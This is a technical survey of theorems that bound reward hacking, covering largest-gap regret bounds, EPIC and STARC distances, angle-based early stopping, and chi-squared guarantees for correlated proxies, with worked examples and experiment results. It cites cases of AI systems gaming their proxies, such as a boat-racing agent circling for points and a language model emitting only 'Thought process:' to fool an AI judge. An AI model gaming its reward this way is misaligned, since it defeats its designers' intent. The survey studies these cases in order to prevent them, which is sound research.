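*Bounding Goodhart's Law*, a 2018 post on the AI Alignment Forum, derives the same bound and then weakens its premise. It is enough that, on average, the proxy doesn't much underrate the comparison policy's behaviour and doesn't much overrate the trained policy's. The comparison policy can be any policy, including the base. In the post's example, states are points on a line and only point 1 has any true reward. A proxy that gives almost the full reward at point 1 and −10 at point 2 has a largest gap of 10, but an agent that maximises it still does very well because it has no reason to visit point 2.

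*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry in gradient-based training. An output whose proxy reward is below the average at the start of training generally doesn't gain probability, so an error in that reward usually does no harm unless the output was among the best. In the three-action example, a proxy that scored C at −100 would have a largest gap of 90 but would be safe to maximise.

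Before training, designers can use data from the base policy to check for underrating but not for overrating. Overrating concerns the trained policy, which doesn't exist yet and which training will push towards whatever the proxy overrates.

### Whether real proxies have a small largest gap

The main objection to all of these bounds is that realistic proxies are badly wrong in some cases. In a comment on *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, Abram Demski said a uniform bound is often very unrealistic, because the error is likely to be very high in a few cases, such as when an agent fools its proxy entirely. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered assuming a largest gap but decided against it because the assumption failed in all their examples. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for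 points and losing every race. Language models can find such errors too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the model ended up writing only opening phrases such as "Thought process:", which the AI judge kept rewarding.

Many rewards are bounded, which limits g, but this limit alone is too loose for the guarantee to show any improvement. A program that checks answers may return only 0 or 1, and if the true reward also lies between 0 and 1, then g is at most 1. With g = 1, the penalty is 2H, but the proxy return can rise by at most H in a run of H steps.

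Everitt and colleagues show that the weakness extends beyond this bound. All their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they prove that if the proxy can be wrong in any way, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible true reward R with 1 − R. Some pattern of errors makes both produce the same observed rewards, so the agent can't tell which is the true one, and any policy that does well under R does badly under 1 − R. For their positive results, they limit the number of states where the proxy is wrong but allow large errors in those states.

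Capping the proxy can still help in practice because it can remove the incentive to seek out a bad action, an effect these bounds don't capture. Suppose the designers in the three-action example cap the proxy at 1. The true reward of C is −10, so the error there is still 11 and the bound is still useless. But B and C now have the same proxy reward, so training with a KL penalty raises their probabilities in proportion, and B stays 499 times as likely as C. Even a policy that never chooses A chooses C only 0.2% of the time, and its true return is 0.98, twice the base policy's. Without the KL penalty, though, an optimiser could settle on C as easily as on B.

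Another reply is to improve the proxy until its largest gap from the true reward is small. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that a proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward for a highly capable agent to maximise it without catastrophe. The regret bound implies that a proxy is safe to maximise if its largest gap is small enough, so a proxy with such a gap must contain at least that much information.

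The minimum is roughly the information needed to identify a safe outcome multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the proxy must cover. It must cover more than one because any particular outcome may turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent, the paper suggests terabytes of information per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes, which would make a small gap unachievable.

These figures are very sensitive to the inputs. For example, if safety requires a value of 0.5, optimising an unrelated reward achieves about 0.01, and even the most attainable outcome is available only one time in a billion, the formula gives about 290 megabytes, which is quite feasible. The main theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome carries no information about the reward of another, whereas human preferences have many regularities that a proxy could learn. The paper relaxes this assumption only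 for clusters of outcomes with identical rewards. So the theorem gives some reason to doubt that designers can make the gap small everywhere, but it doesn't show that they can't.

Large gaps also occur in ordinary problems. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse whose managers misjudge both the demand and the cost of holding stock, which they put at 3.8 per unit instead of 4. At the maximum stock of 500 units, their estimate of the daily cost is off by 100. But the best policy for the mistaken model soon keeps stock at 2 units or fewer, where the error is at most 0.4. With γ = 0.75, the largest gap gives a regret bound of 800 for the cost error alone. The bound would be 3.2 if the gap were 0.4 everywhere.

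If costs have no upper limit, the largest gap can be infinite. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore divide the error in each state by a weight that grows in extreme states, and use the largest weighted error instead. They also require that the expected weight grow by at most a factor κ per step under the policies being compared, with γκ below 1, so that these policies don't drift towards extreme states too quickly. In the warehouse example, this gives much tighter bounds at the stock levels that occur. The premise now restricts both the reward error and where the policies go. A weaker premise that also involves both reward and policy is that the proxy correlates with the true reward on what the base policy visits.

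## Limiting the angle between the two rewards and stopping early

The largest gap between two rewards is a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way. Doubling a reward changes most of its values but not how it ranks policies. Conversely, 0.001 times the true reward differs very little from −0.001 times it, yet maximising one minimises the other. A more useful distance would measure only the differences that affect how policies are ranked.

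### Which changes leave the ranking alone

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, rely on a theorem that gives a complete list of these changes. The theorem covers rewards that depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a. In a given environment, two such rewards rank all policies identically if and only if three operations can turn one into the other. Two of these are multiplying by a positive constant and changing how the reward depends on s′ while keeping its average for each state and action the same.

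The remaining operation is potential shaping, which takes any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a run, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the difference in return between any two policies stays the same. If Φ is 1,000 in one state and 0 elsewhere, the largest gap between the shaped reward and the original is about 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the regret bound based on this gap is about 200,000, but the actual regret from maximising the shaped reward is zero.

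### EPIC and STARC distances

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first replaces each reward with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S, A and S′ are independent random draws from fixed distributions over states and actions. Shaping has no effect on C(R). For example, raising Φ(s) lowers R(s, a, s′) and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect positive correlation to 1 for perfect negative correlation.

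If an agent maximises the proxy completely, its regret under the true reward R is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is a number such that, for every transition, K times its coverage probability is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time step. K is never below 1, and it is very large if the coverage distribution seldom includes what the optimised agent ends up doing. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, a distance of 0.01 limits the regret to 16 times ‖R‖₂.

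Skalse and colleagues object to measuring loss relative to ‖R‖₂. This norm can be large even when the best and worst policies have almost the same return, so a loss that is small relative to ‖R‖₂ may be most of the difference between those returns. They also show that EPIC can give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically.

Their own STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances remove both faults. One first standardises each reward so that shaping and redistribution over next states make no difference. A simple way is to replace the reward with the advantage of each action under some fixed policy. One then divides by the length of the result, to remove scale, and measures how far apart the two standardised rewards are. The distance d is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies identically. If a new policy's proxy return is at least the base policy's, then

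loss in true return ≤ U · (best true return − worst true return) · d

where U is a constant for the environment and the chosen distance. This covers any two policies, so training need not reach the optimum. There is also a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant L. For any two rewards, some change of policy doesn't lower the proxy return but costs at least that much true return. No other distance can therefore improve on STARC by more than a constant factor.

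In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimating the distance from samples was harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.90, though the correct value was 0. The estimate for the true reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates put the test rewards in the expected order, but errors this large would make them of little use in the bound.

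Even with exact distances, the upper bound only limits the size of the loss. It doesn't guarantee that a gain in proxy reward comes with a gain in true reward, and the lower bound shows that at any distance above zero, some gain in proxy reward comes with a loss in true reward.

### A proxy that is safe for every change of policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if, for some pair of policies, the first policy has a higher return under one reward and the second has a higher return under the other. They call a reward trivial if it gives every policy the same return. They prove that if two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, they must rank all policies identically.

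Treat the two rewards as directions in the space of occupancy measures, ignoring any part that doesn't affect comparisons between policies, and scale both to length one. If they differ, a step along the true reward's direction minus the proxy's raises the true return and lowers the proxy return, and a step the opposite way raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. A policy that gives every action some probability has room to take a small step either way.

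Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if each policy either always or never cleans a given room, but it can be hacked if policies can be random. Suppose one policy always cleans just the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans each of the other rooms 40% of the time. The first policy gets more proxy reward than the second (1 versus 0.8) but less true reward (1 versus 1.8).

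Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because the theorem applies to any set of policies that contains a small region with room to move in every direction. It doesn't apply to finite sets, for which Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to their result, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. On a line, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or as all equal, so two rewards can't partially agree.

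The smallest useful finite set of policies contains only the trained policy and the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies the definition to just this pair when it proves that its repaired proxy is not hackable. This is much closer to what designers need, since they don't care whether the proxy misranks two policies that training will never produce. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy might undervalue a policy that solves climate change, but the robot would never find that policy. They conclude that designers must prevent hacking by restricting the available policies or limiting optimisation.

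### Why the true return turns down

Karwowski and colleagues worked out how far optimisation can safely go if the designers know roughly how wrong the proxy is. They treat each reward as a direction in the polytope of occupancy measures described earlier. Part of the reward vector may point out of the flat space that contains the polytope. No policy can move in that direction, so they remove that part by projection. For a single decision, this means subtracting the reward's average over the actions. The projected angle θ is the angle between the projected proxy and the projected true reward. It is equivalent to a STARC distance up to constant factors, and it is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

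Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, this direction is the projected proxy, and if θ is below 90 degrees, the true return rises too. Eventually some action's probability reaches zero, so the path meets a face of the polytope and has to turn to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy return, but it may lower the true return.

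A milder version of the three-action example shows this. The true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 4 and 1, the proxy rewards are 0, 4 and 5, and the base policy chooses each action a third of the time. The projected angle is 57 degrees.

| Point on the path | A | B | C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 1.67 |
| Path meets a face | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 4.56 | 2.33 |
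| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

At first, training takes probability from A, which both rewards score lowest. Once A has none left, the only way to raise the proxy return is to move probability from B to C, which lowers the true return.

### The stopping rule

The change of direction also shows up in the proxy return, which designers can measure. The proxy return rises by 3.74 per unit of distance moved through the polytope on the first leg of the path, but by only 0.71 on the second.

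The theorem behind the rule concerns any two policies with occupancy measures q (old) and p (new), and any θ up to 90 degrees. Some reward within θ of the proxy gives the new policy a lower return than the old one if and only if

proxy gain / |p − q| < sin θ · |projected proxy|

where the bars denote ordinary length. The proof takes three steps:

1. A reward gives the new policy a lower return exactly when it makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the change p − q.
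2. A reward within θ of the proxy can be up to θ farther from p − q than the proxy is. So one of these rewards passes 90 degrees exactly when the proxy's own angle with p − q is more than 90° − θ.
3. The cosine of the proxy's angle with p − q is the proxy gain divided by |p − q| and by the length of the projected proxy. The cosine of 90° − θ is sin θ. Larger angles have smaller cosines, which gives the inequality.

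The paper states the theorem for angles θ up to 180 degrees, but it can't hold beyond 90. Above 90 degrees, sin θ decreases as θ grows, so the test would become easier to pass as the proxy got worse.

The resulting stopping rule is to halt before the first step whose proxy gain per unit of distance is less than sin θ times the projected proxy's length. (The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, but its corollary states it correctly.) No earlier step lowers the true return, whichever reward within θ of the proxy is the true one. On a path of steepest ascent, the gain per unit of distance never increases, so once a step fails the test, all later steps fail too. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the stopping point has the best worst-case true return of any point on the path.

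In the example, the threshold is sin 57° × 3.74, or about 3.14. The first leg passes and the second fails, so training stops at the face with a true return of 2.33, the highest on the path. The rule therefore guarantees an improvement here.

The guarantee depends on the designers' choice of θ. They stop training sooner than necessary if they set it too high, and may lose all protection if they set it too low. Suppose they believed the angle in the example was at most 10 degrees. The threshold would be 0.65, the second leg would pass at 0.71, and training would run to the end, as it would without a stopping rule. The true return there is 1.00, which is worse than the base policy's.

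Designers who can sometimes consult the true reward, for instance by paying for expert judgement, can collect more information whenever the rule would stop training. They can then use it to improve the proxy, lower θ and continue training. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this reaches the best policy for the true reward, provided that the information eventually brings θ to zero.

### The experiments

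Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in 2023 on small artificial environments: grids up to 14 squares wide, some with a cliff, random environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees. They generated a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended them in varying proportions to make proxies at different angles. They optimised each proxy with increasing strength and recorded the true return.

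In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true return peaked and then fell. That rate depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed proxy would fail. Larger angles tended to produce larger falls. No such falls occurred with the stopping rule.

Stopping early lost 44% of the true reward on average in the cliff environments, about 30% in ordinary grids with random rewards, 20% in the trees and 10% in the random environments. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, but the worst losses in every type of environment were close to 100%. In some runs, stopping early did better than full optimisation, by as much as 62%.

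Such losses are expected from a rule that guards against every reward within θ. It stops when one possible true reward is about to fall, even though most of the others would continue to rise. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly when avoiding a fall matters more than performance. The method is also hard to apply to large systems. Even in these experiments, exact projection took too much computation, so the researchers approximated the path of steepest ascent.

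### How the weighting decides the verdict

The projected angle gives every state-action pair equal weight, however rarely any policy reaches it. In the original three-action example, where C has a true reward of −10 and a proxy reward of 5, the projected rewards are (3, 4, −7) and (−2, −1, 3). The angle between them is about 164 degrees, so the proxy is almost the opposite of the true reward. But if the actions are weighted by their probabilities under the base policy, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.65, or an angle of about 50 degrees.

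Each figure correctly predicts the result of a different kind of training. Steepest ascent through the polytope moves probability to C as readily as to any other action, and the true return falls from the first step. The repeated updates described earlier multiply each probability by a factor, so C gained little at first and the true return rose before it fell.

EPIC has the same ambiguity because someone has to choose the coverage distribution. In this example, the EPIC distance is 0.99 with equal weights and 0.42 with the base policy's weights. But the policy that maximises the proxy always picks C, which has a base probability of 0.001, so switching from equal weights to the base policy's weights raises K from 3 to 1,000. The regret bound therefore grows from about 48 to about 6,700 times ‖R‖₂, even though the distance is smaller.

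Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how someone divides up the possible actions. Suppose the designers list 1,000 phrasings of the refusal A and 1,000 phrasings of the sound answer B as separate actions, and every policy spreads its probability evenly over the phrasings. Nothing about the task has changed, but the angle drops from 164 degrees to about 37. The theorem now applies, with a threshold of about 13.6:

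| | Proxy gain per unit of distance | Passes the test | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 22.4 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Policy 2 | 5.0 | No | −1.00 |
| Policy 3 | 14.5 | Yes | 0.06 |

The test now separates the two policies that improve the true return from the one that lowers it. This works because the longer list gives A and B most of the weight, roughly as the base policy does. If the designers also split C into 1,000 phrasings, the angle returns to 164 degrees and the guarantee no longer applies.

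In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that bounding the angle assumes away the real problem. In the usual examples, such as a bounty on dead snakes that leads people to breed them, the proxy is reasonable for familiar behaviour but fails completely once behaviour changes. A co-author largely agreed, replying that two rewards can seem close on one policy's behaviour without being close in angle, and that many familiar failures are of this kind. The mathematics leads to weighting states and actions equally, and a small angle roughly means that the rewards agree across most of them, including unfamiliar ones. The co-author therefore thought the results most useful when designers can keep estimating the angle as the policy changes during training.

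That reply defends the theorem, but designers still have to measure the angle θ, which is difficult. Data from the base policy can't establish that θ is small, because the base policy may almost never visit most of the states and actions that count towards it.

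## Correlation on what the base policy visits, and the chi-squared limit

Before training starts, designers can check how well the proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. They have experts judge a sample of that behaviour and compare the judgements with the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues (ICLR 2025) prove a guarantee that assumes such a correlation. The assumption allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount about behaviour that the base policy rarely shows, so the guarantee weakens as the new policy moves towards such behaviour, as measured by chi-squared divergence.

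### The premise

As before, q is the occupancy measure of the base policy, p that of the new policy, R the true reward and R̃ the proxy. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of R and R̃ over the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. To standardise a reward, subtract the base policy's return and divide by the standard deviation:

Z = (R − J(base, R)) / σ and Z̃ = (R̃ − J(base, R̃)) / σ̃

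Z and Z̃ each have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Their correlation r is the average of Z · Z̃ under that policy, and R̃ is a correlated proxy if r is above zero.

In the three-action example, σ is 0.600, σ̃ is 0.520 and the correlation r is 0.65. Without C, r would be 1, so the proxy's error on that rare action is the only reason r is lower.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked that real cases of reward hacking fit this premise. They used the traffic simulator and four other tasks:

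- In a simulated pandemic, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- For the diabetes patient, the proxy is the cost of insulin and the true reward is health.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy pays extra for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants look watered.
- For a language model, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

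In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible base policy, but training on the proxy alone pushed the true return below the base policy's. For the language model, the true return fell from 16.4 to 9.2.

### The theorem and its proof

For any policy that never visits a state-action pair the base policy never visits,

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

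where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of p from q. The proof takes five steps.

1. Standardise both rewards. The new policy's average of Z is then the true gain divided by σ, and its average of Z̃ is the proxy gain divided by σ̃.
2. Subtract r times the standardised true reward from the standardised proxy, and call the remainder D = Z̃ − rZ. The base policy's average of D is zero, so the new policy's average of D equals the sum of (p − q) · D over all pairs.
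3. Write each term of that sum as a product of √q · D and (p − q)/√q. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the product of the two root sums of squares. The sum is therefore at most √(Σ q·D²) · √(Σ (p − q)²/q), and the second factor is √χ².
4. Compute the first factor. Under the base policy, D has variance 1 + r² − 2r · r = 1 − r².
5. Combine these. Proxy gain/σ̃ minus r times true gain/σ is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Rearranging and dividing by r, which is positive, gives the theorem.

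The condition on visits is essential. Suppose the base policy chose A and B half the time each and never chose C. The correlation would be 1 and the penalty would be zero, but the policy that maximises the proxy would still choose C and get −10. The correlation is measured only on what the base policy visits, so it gives no information about anything else. Chi-squared is infinite for a policy that does anything the base policy never does, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that policy, even if the new behaviour is good.

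An ordinary language model gives every permitted text some probability, so it meets the condition automatically, but chi-squared can still be enormous.

### The three policies

| | Chi-squared | Proxy gain | Lower bound on true gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.186 | 0.50 |
| Policy 2 | 10.02 | 0.50 | −1.33 | −1.00 |
| Policy 3 | 2.52 | 0.66 | 0.058 | 0.06 |

For Policy 1, the standardised proxy gain is 0.5/0.520 = 0.962 and the penalty is 0.760 × 1.00 = 0.760. The difference is 0.202, and multiplying it by σ/r = 0.923 gives 0.186.

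This bound ranks the three policies correctly, whereas the bound from the largest gap ranked them in reverse order. It does better because it divides each squared change in probability by the base probability. Policy 1 moves half the probability from A to B, both common, which adds about 0.5 to chi-squared for each. Policy 2 moves only a tenth of the probability, but it moves it to C, which has a base probability of 0.001, so this adds 0.01/0.001 = 10.

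Policy 3 has a guaranteed gain of 0.058 even though it chooses C on 4% of its runs, because the theorem concerns only the average.

### The penalised objective

The designers want to make the lower bound as large as possible. They can multiply it by the positive constant rσ̃/σ and drop the base policy's proxy return, since neither step affects which policy is best. What remains is

maximise J(new, R̃) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ̃ · √(1 − r²)

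So the theory supplies the weight of the penalty, whereas designers have to choose the KL coefficient β by other means. With a perfect correlation λ is zero, and as the correlation approaches zero λ approaches σ̃. (Designers still need r, and estimating it takes some access to the true reward.)

In the example, λ is 0.395. The policy that maximises the objective never chooses A, chooses B 98.7% of the time and chooses C 1.3% of the time. The theorem guarantees it a gain of at least 0.231, and its actual gain is 0.371.

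The penalty stops the drift towards C by lowering C's reward as C becomes more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues train with an adjusted reward, which is the proxy minus (λ/√χ²) times the ratio p/q for that state and action. At the best policy in the example, λ/√χ² is 0.374. C is 12.67 times as likely as under the base policy, so its adjusted reward is 5 − 0.374 × 12.67, or about 0.26. B is 1.98 times as likely, and its adjusted reward is also about 0.26. Shifting more probability to C would lower its adjusted reward below B's, so training doesn't shift any more.

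Because the bound uses the square root of χ², it shrinks in proportion when a new policy is diluted. If a designer follows the new policy on a random tenth of runs and the base policy on the rest, the proxy gain and √χ² both fall to a tenth, and so does the bound. Diluting Policy 2 this way makes its bound less negative but never positive so, as with KL limits, a smaller step in the same direction doesn't make a failed guarantee succeed.

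The factor 1/r in the theorem might suggest that a weaker correlation gives a better guarantee. The opposite is true, because a weaker correlation also raises the penalty. For a given policy and a given standardised proxy gain, the bound always rises with r. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove, in their Lemma A.2, that the guaranteed gain is at most

σ · √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r

This follows because the standardised proxy gain can't exceed √χ², again by Cauchy-Schwarz. The last factor is 0.37 at r = 0.65 but only 0.05 at r = 0.1, so a weak proxy allows only a small guaranteed gain for the same change in behaviour.

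### The worst reward with the same correlation

Policy 1 gained 0.50 against a guarantee of 0.186, and part of that difference arises because the proof gives a looser bound than necessary. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the worst case exactly. For a given policy, they find the lowest return it could get under any reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. They then look for the policy whose lowest return is highest, an approach they call Max-Min.

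The set of possible rewards isn't convex, so Liu and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers and then a geometric argument to show that their solution is the true minimum. The geometry gives a short proof of the bound. Here z denotes the standardised proxy gain.

1. Split the standardised true reward into the part that the proxy predicts and a remainder: Z = rZ̃ + √(1 − r²) · U. Under the base policy, U has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with Z̃.
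2. The true gain divided by σ is therefore r · z + √(1 − r²) · u, where u is the new policy's average of U.
3. Split the relative change in probability, p/q − 1, in the same way. Its average square under the base policy is χ². The part in line with the proxy accounts for z² of that, which leaves χ² − z² for everything else.
4. U has no correlation with the proxy, so only the remaining part of the change can affect u. By Cauchy-Schwarz, u is at least −√(χ² − z²).

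The result is

true gain / σ ≥ r · z − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − z²)

For every policy, some reward with correlation r makes this an equality, so no better bound is possible from the same information. The earlier bound is looser because its proof allows the whole change in behaviour to align with the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward. The earlier bound is exact only in that case, where the true gain is zero.

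In the example, the new bound is 0.250 for Policy 1, −1.00 for Policy 2 and 0.060 for Policy 3. The bounds for Policies 2 and 3 equal the actual gains.

They match because a standardised reward on three actions is three numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and only two such sets of numbers have correlation 0.65 with the proxy. One is the true reward. The other, rescaled to the same standard deviation and shifted so that A is 0, gives B about 0.5 and C about 17.5.

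| | Gain if C is worth −10 and B is worth 1 | Gain if C is worth 17.5 and B is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Policy 2 | −1.00 | 1.75 |
| Policy 3 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

The bound for each policy is the smaller number in its row. For Policies 2 and 3, that number comes from the true reward. For Policy 1, it comes from the other reward, so the bound is half the actual gain.

With more actions, infinitely many rewards have the required correlation, and such exact matches would be rare.

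A bound that uses only the correlation has to allow for the second reward, although anyone who knew that C was a harmful fabrication would rule that reward out. Doing so would raise Policy 1's guarantee to its full gain of 0.50.

The two bounds are positive for exactly the same policies. Squaring and rearranging either one gives the same test:

proxy gain / √χ² > σ̃ · √(1 − r²)

This is Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule with length and angle measured differently. If r is the cosine of an angle θ, then √(1 − r²) is sin θ, and √χ² replaces the plain distance between the occupancy measures. States and actions now count according to how often the base policy visits them. In the example the threshold is 0.395, so Policy 1 (0.50) and Policy 3 (0.42) pass, and Policy 2 (0.16) fails.

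So the refinement changes the size of the guarantee, and therefore which policy has the best one, but it doesn't certify any policy that the original theorem misses. The Max-Min policy in the example never chooses A, chooses B 99.0% of the time and C 1.0% of the time. It gains 0.402 under both possible rewards, so its guaranteed and actual gains are the same. The policy from the original objective gained less, 0.371. Always choosing B would gain 0.511, but only 0.233 if the second reward were the true one.

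### When a positive bound is possible

For a single decision, some policy always has a positive bound. One such policy multiplies the base policy's probability of each action by 1 + c · Z̃, with c small enough that no probability becomes negative. This makes actions more likely in proportion to how far their proxy reward is above average. By the definition of correlation, the true gain is exactly c · r · σ, whatever the true reward is. The Max-Min policy above uses the largest possible c.

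In Lemma A.4, Laidlaw and colleagues make the stronger claim that for every r between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which the bound can be positive and the policy with the best bound is also the best policy for the true reward. Their published proof mistakenly halves the chi-squared divergence. With the correct value, their construction works only for r above one half.

A simpler construction covers every r. Suppose an agent chooses among three answers, two good and one bad, with true rewards 1, 1 and 0. Raters like only the first, so the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The base policy gives the first answer half the time and the bad answer with probability w, so the correlation r is √(w/(1 − w)). With w = 0.1, r is one third. The policy with the best bound always gives the first answer, and no policy can do better. The original theorem guarantees a gain of 0.051, and the Max-Min bound guarantees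 0.1, which is the actual gain.

Lemma A.3 shows that for every r between 0 and 1, there is also a problem in which some policy would raise both the proxy return and the true return, but no policy has a bound above zero.

The construction for r = 0.5 is easy to check by hand. At a hypothetical help desk, one customer in three has a faulty product and gets a replacement whatever the agent does. For the other customers, the base policy picks one of two answers at random.

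| | First answer | Second answer | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases under the base policy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| True reward | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Proxy reward (customer rating) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Always giving the first answer would raise the true return from 0 to 0.67 and the proxy return from 0 to 0.33. But the original bound for that policy is −0.49 and the exact worst case is −0.33.

The pessimism is justified, given what the designers know. A reward of 0 for the first answer, 1 for the second and −1 for a replacement also has a correlation of 0.5 with the ratings. If that were the true reward, always giving the first answer would lose 0.33. The ratings correlate with this reward only because customers with faulty products are unhappy, which the agent can't change. The designers can't tell from a correlation of 0.5 whether the ratings are a guide to the choice the agent does control.

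In this case the designers can get a stronger guarantee from the same data by subtracting the average rating for each type of customer. This doesn't change how any two policies compare, because the agent has no influence over which customers arrive. The ratings become 0.5, −0.5 and 0, their correlation with the true reward rises to 1, and the theorem guarantees the full gain of 0.67. The same adjustment seems sensible for language models when the reward model is fitted to choices between answers to the same prompt, because those choices contain no information about which prompts deserve higher scores overall.

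In longer tasks the agent can influence which states it reaches, but the environment limits how much. It may be unable to change its occupancy measure in the direction the proxy favours without other changes that raise chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore give no general condition for a positive bound, and recommend checking case by case whether the bound is positive.

### Reading the result

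The base policy has a bound of zero, because its proxy gain and chi-squared are both zero. Exactly maximising the penalised objective therefore never gives a negative bound, and so never produces reward hacking, provided that r is correct. However, it may return the base policy itself, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

A positive bound guarantees that the new policy is better than the base policy on average, but not that it is close to optimal. A corollary in the same paper addresses optimality only when the base policy is itself nearly optimal. In that case, the new policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most the base policy's shortfall minus the guaranteed gain.

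A negative bound is no evidence of harm, so a designer who rejects every policy without a positive bound will reject some good ones. Policy 2 has a bound of −1.33 and loses 1.00. But if C had been worth 17.5 and B 0.5, the correlation, the proxy gain and chi-squared, and therefore the bound, would all have been the same, while the policy would have gained 1.75.

### Experiments with Max-Min

Liu and colleagues compared Max-Min with ORPO (Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization), the training method that Laidlaw and colleagues built from the original objective. They trained on the proxy alone in the same five tasks, with five random seeds, then measured the true return and the worst-case return over all rewards with the chosen correlation.

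Both methods need the ratio p/q for whatever the new policy visits. For a language model that answers one prompt at a time, this ratio can be calculated from the two models' probabilities. In the simulators with continuous states, a second neural network estimates it by learning to tell the new policy's visits from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's original code barely trained this network. In the traffic task, its loss stayed at about 1.4, roughly what guessing would give. They trained it for much longer, until the loss fell below 0.2.

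The worst-case scores below are on a scale where the base policy scores zero.

| Task (r used for Max-Min) | True return: base | True return: ORPO | True return: Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (0.3) | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic (0.7) | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (0.9) | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
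| Tomatoes (0.4) | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model (0.4) | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min beat the base policy's true return in all five tasks, while ORPO fell below it in the pandemic task. ORPO had a higher true return than Max-Min in three tasks. Max-Min had the better worst case in every task, often by a very large factor, but it is trained to maximize its worst case. Liu and colleagues chose r for each task by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case score. The r values in the table are therefore settings of the method and may differ from the true correlation.

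None of the worst-case scores is positive, so the theory doesn't guarantee improvement for any of these policies, including the ones that did improve. This is surprising for Max-Min, because the base policy scores zero and exact optimisation could not have scored lower. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, training started from the base policy. The formula is correct, so the likely causes are errors in the estimated ratios and the approximate training algorithm.

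The scores also make some policies look better than they are, because they leave out states and actions that the base policy never visited, where the reward could be arbitrarily bad. ORPO's traffic policy spent about 0.04% of its time there, and Max-Min's spent none. Giving ORPO the better-trained network cut its time there to about 0.02%, but also lowered its true return from −666 to −799. In the pandemic task, the same change raised the true return from −12.8 to −11.1, above the base policy's.

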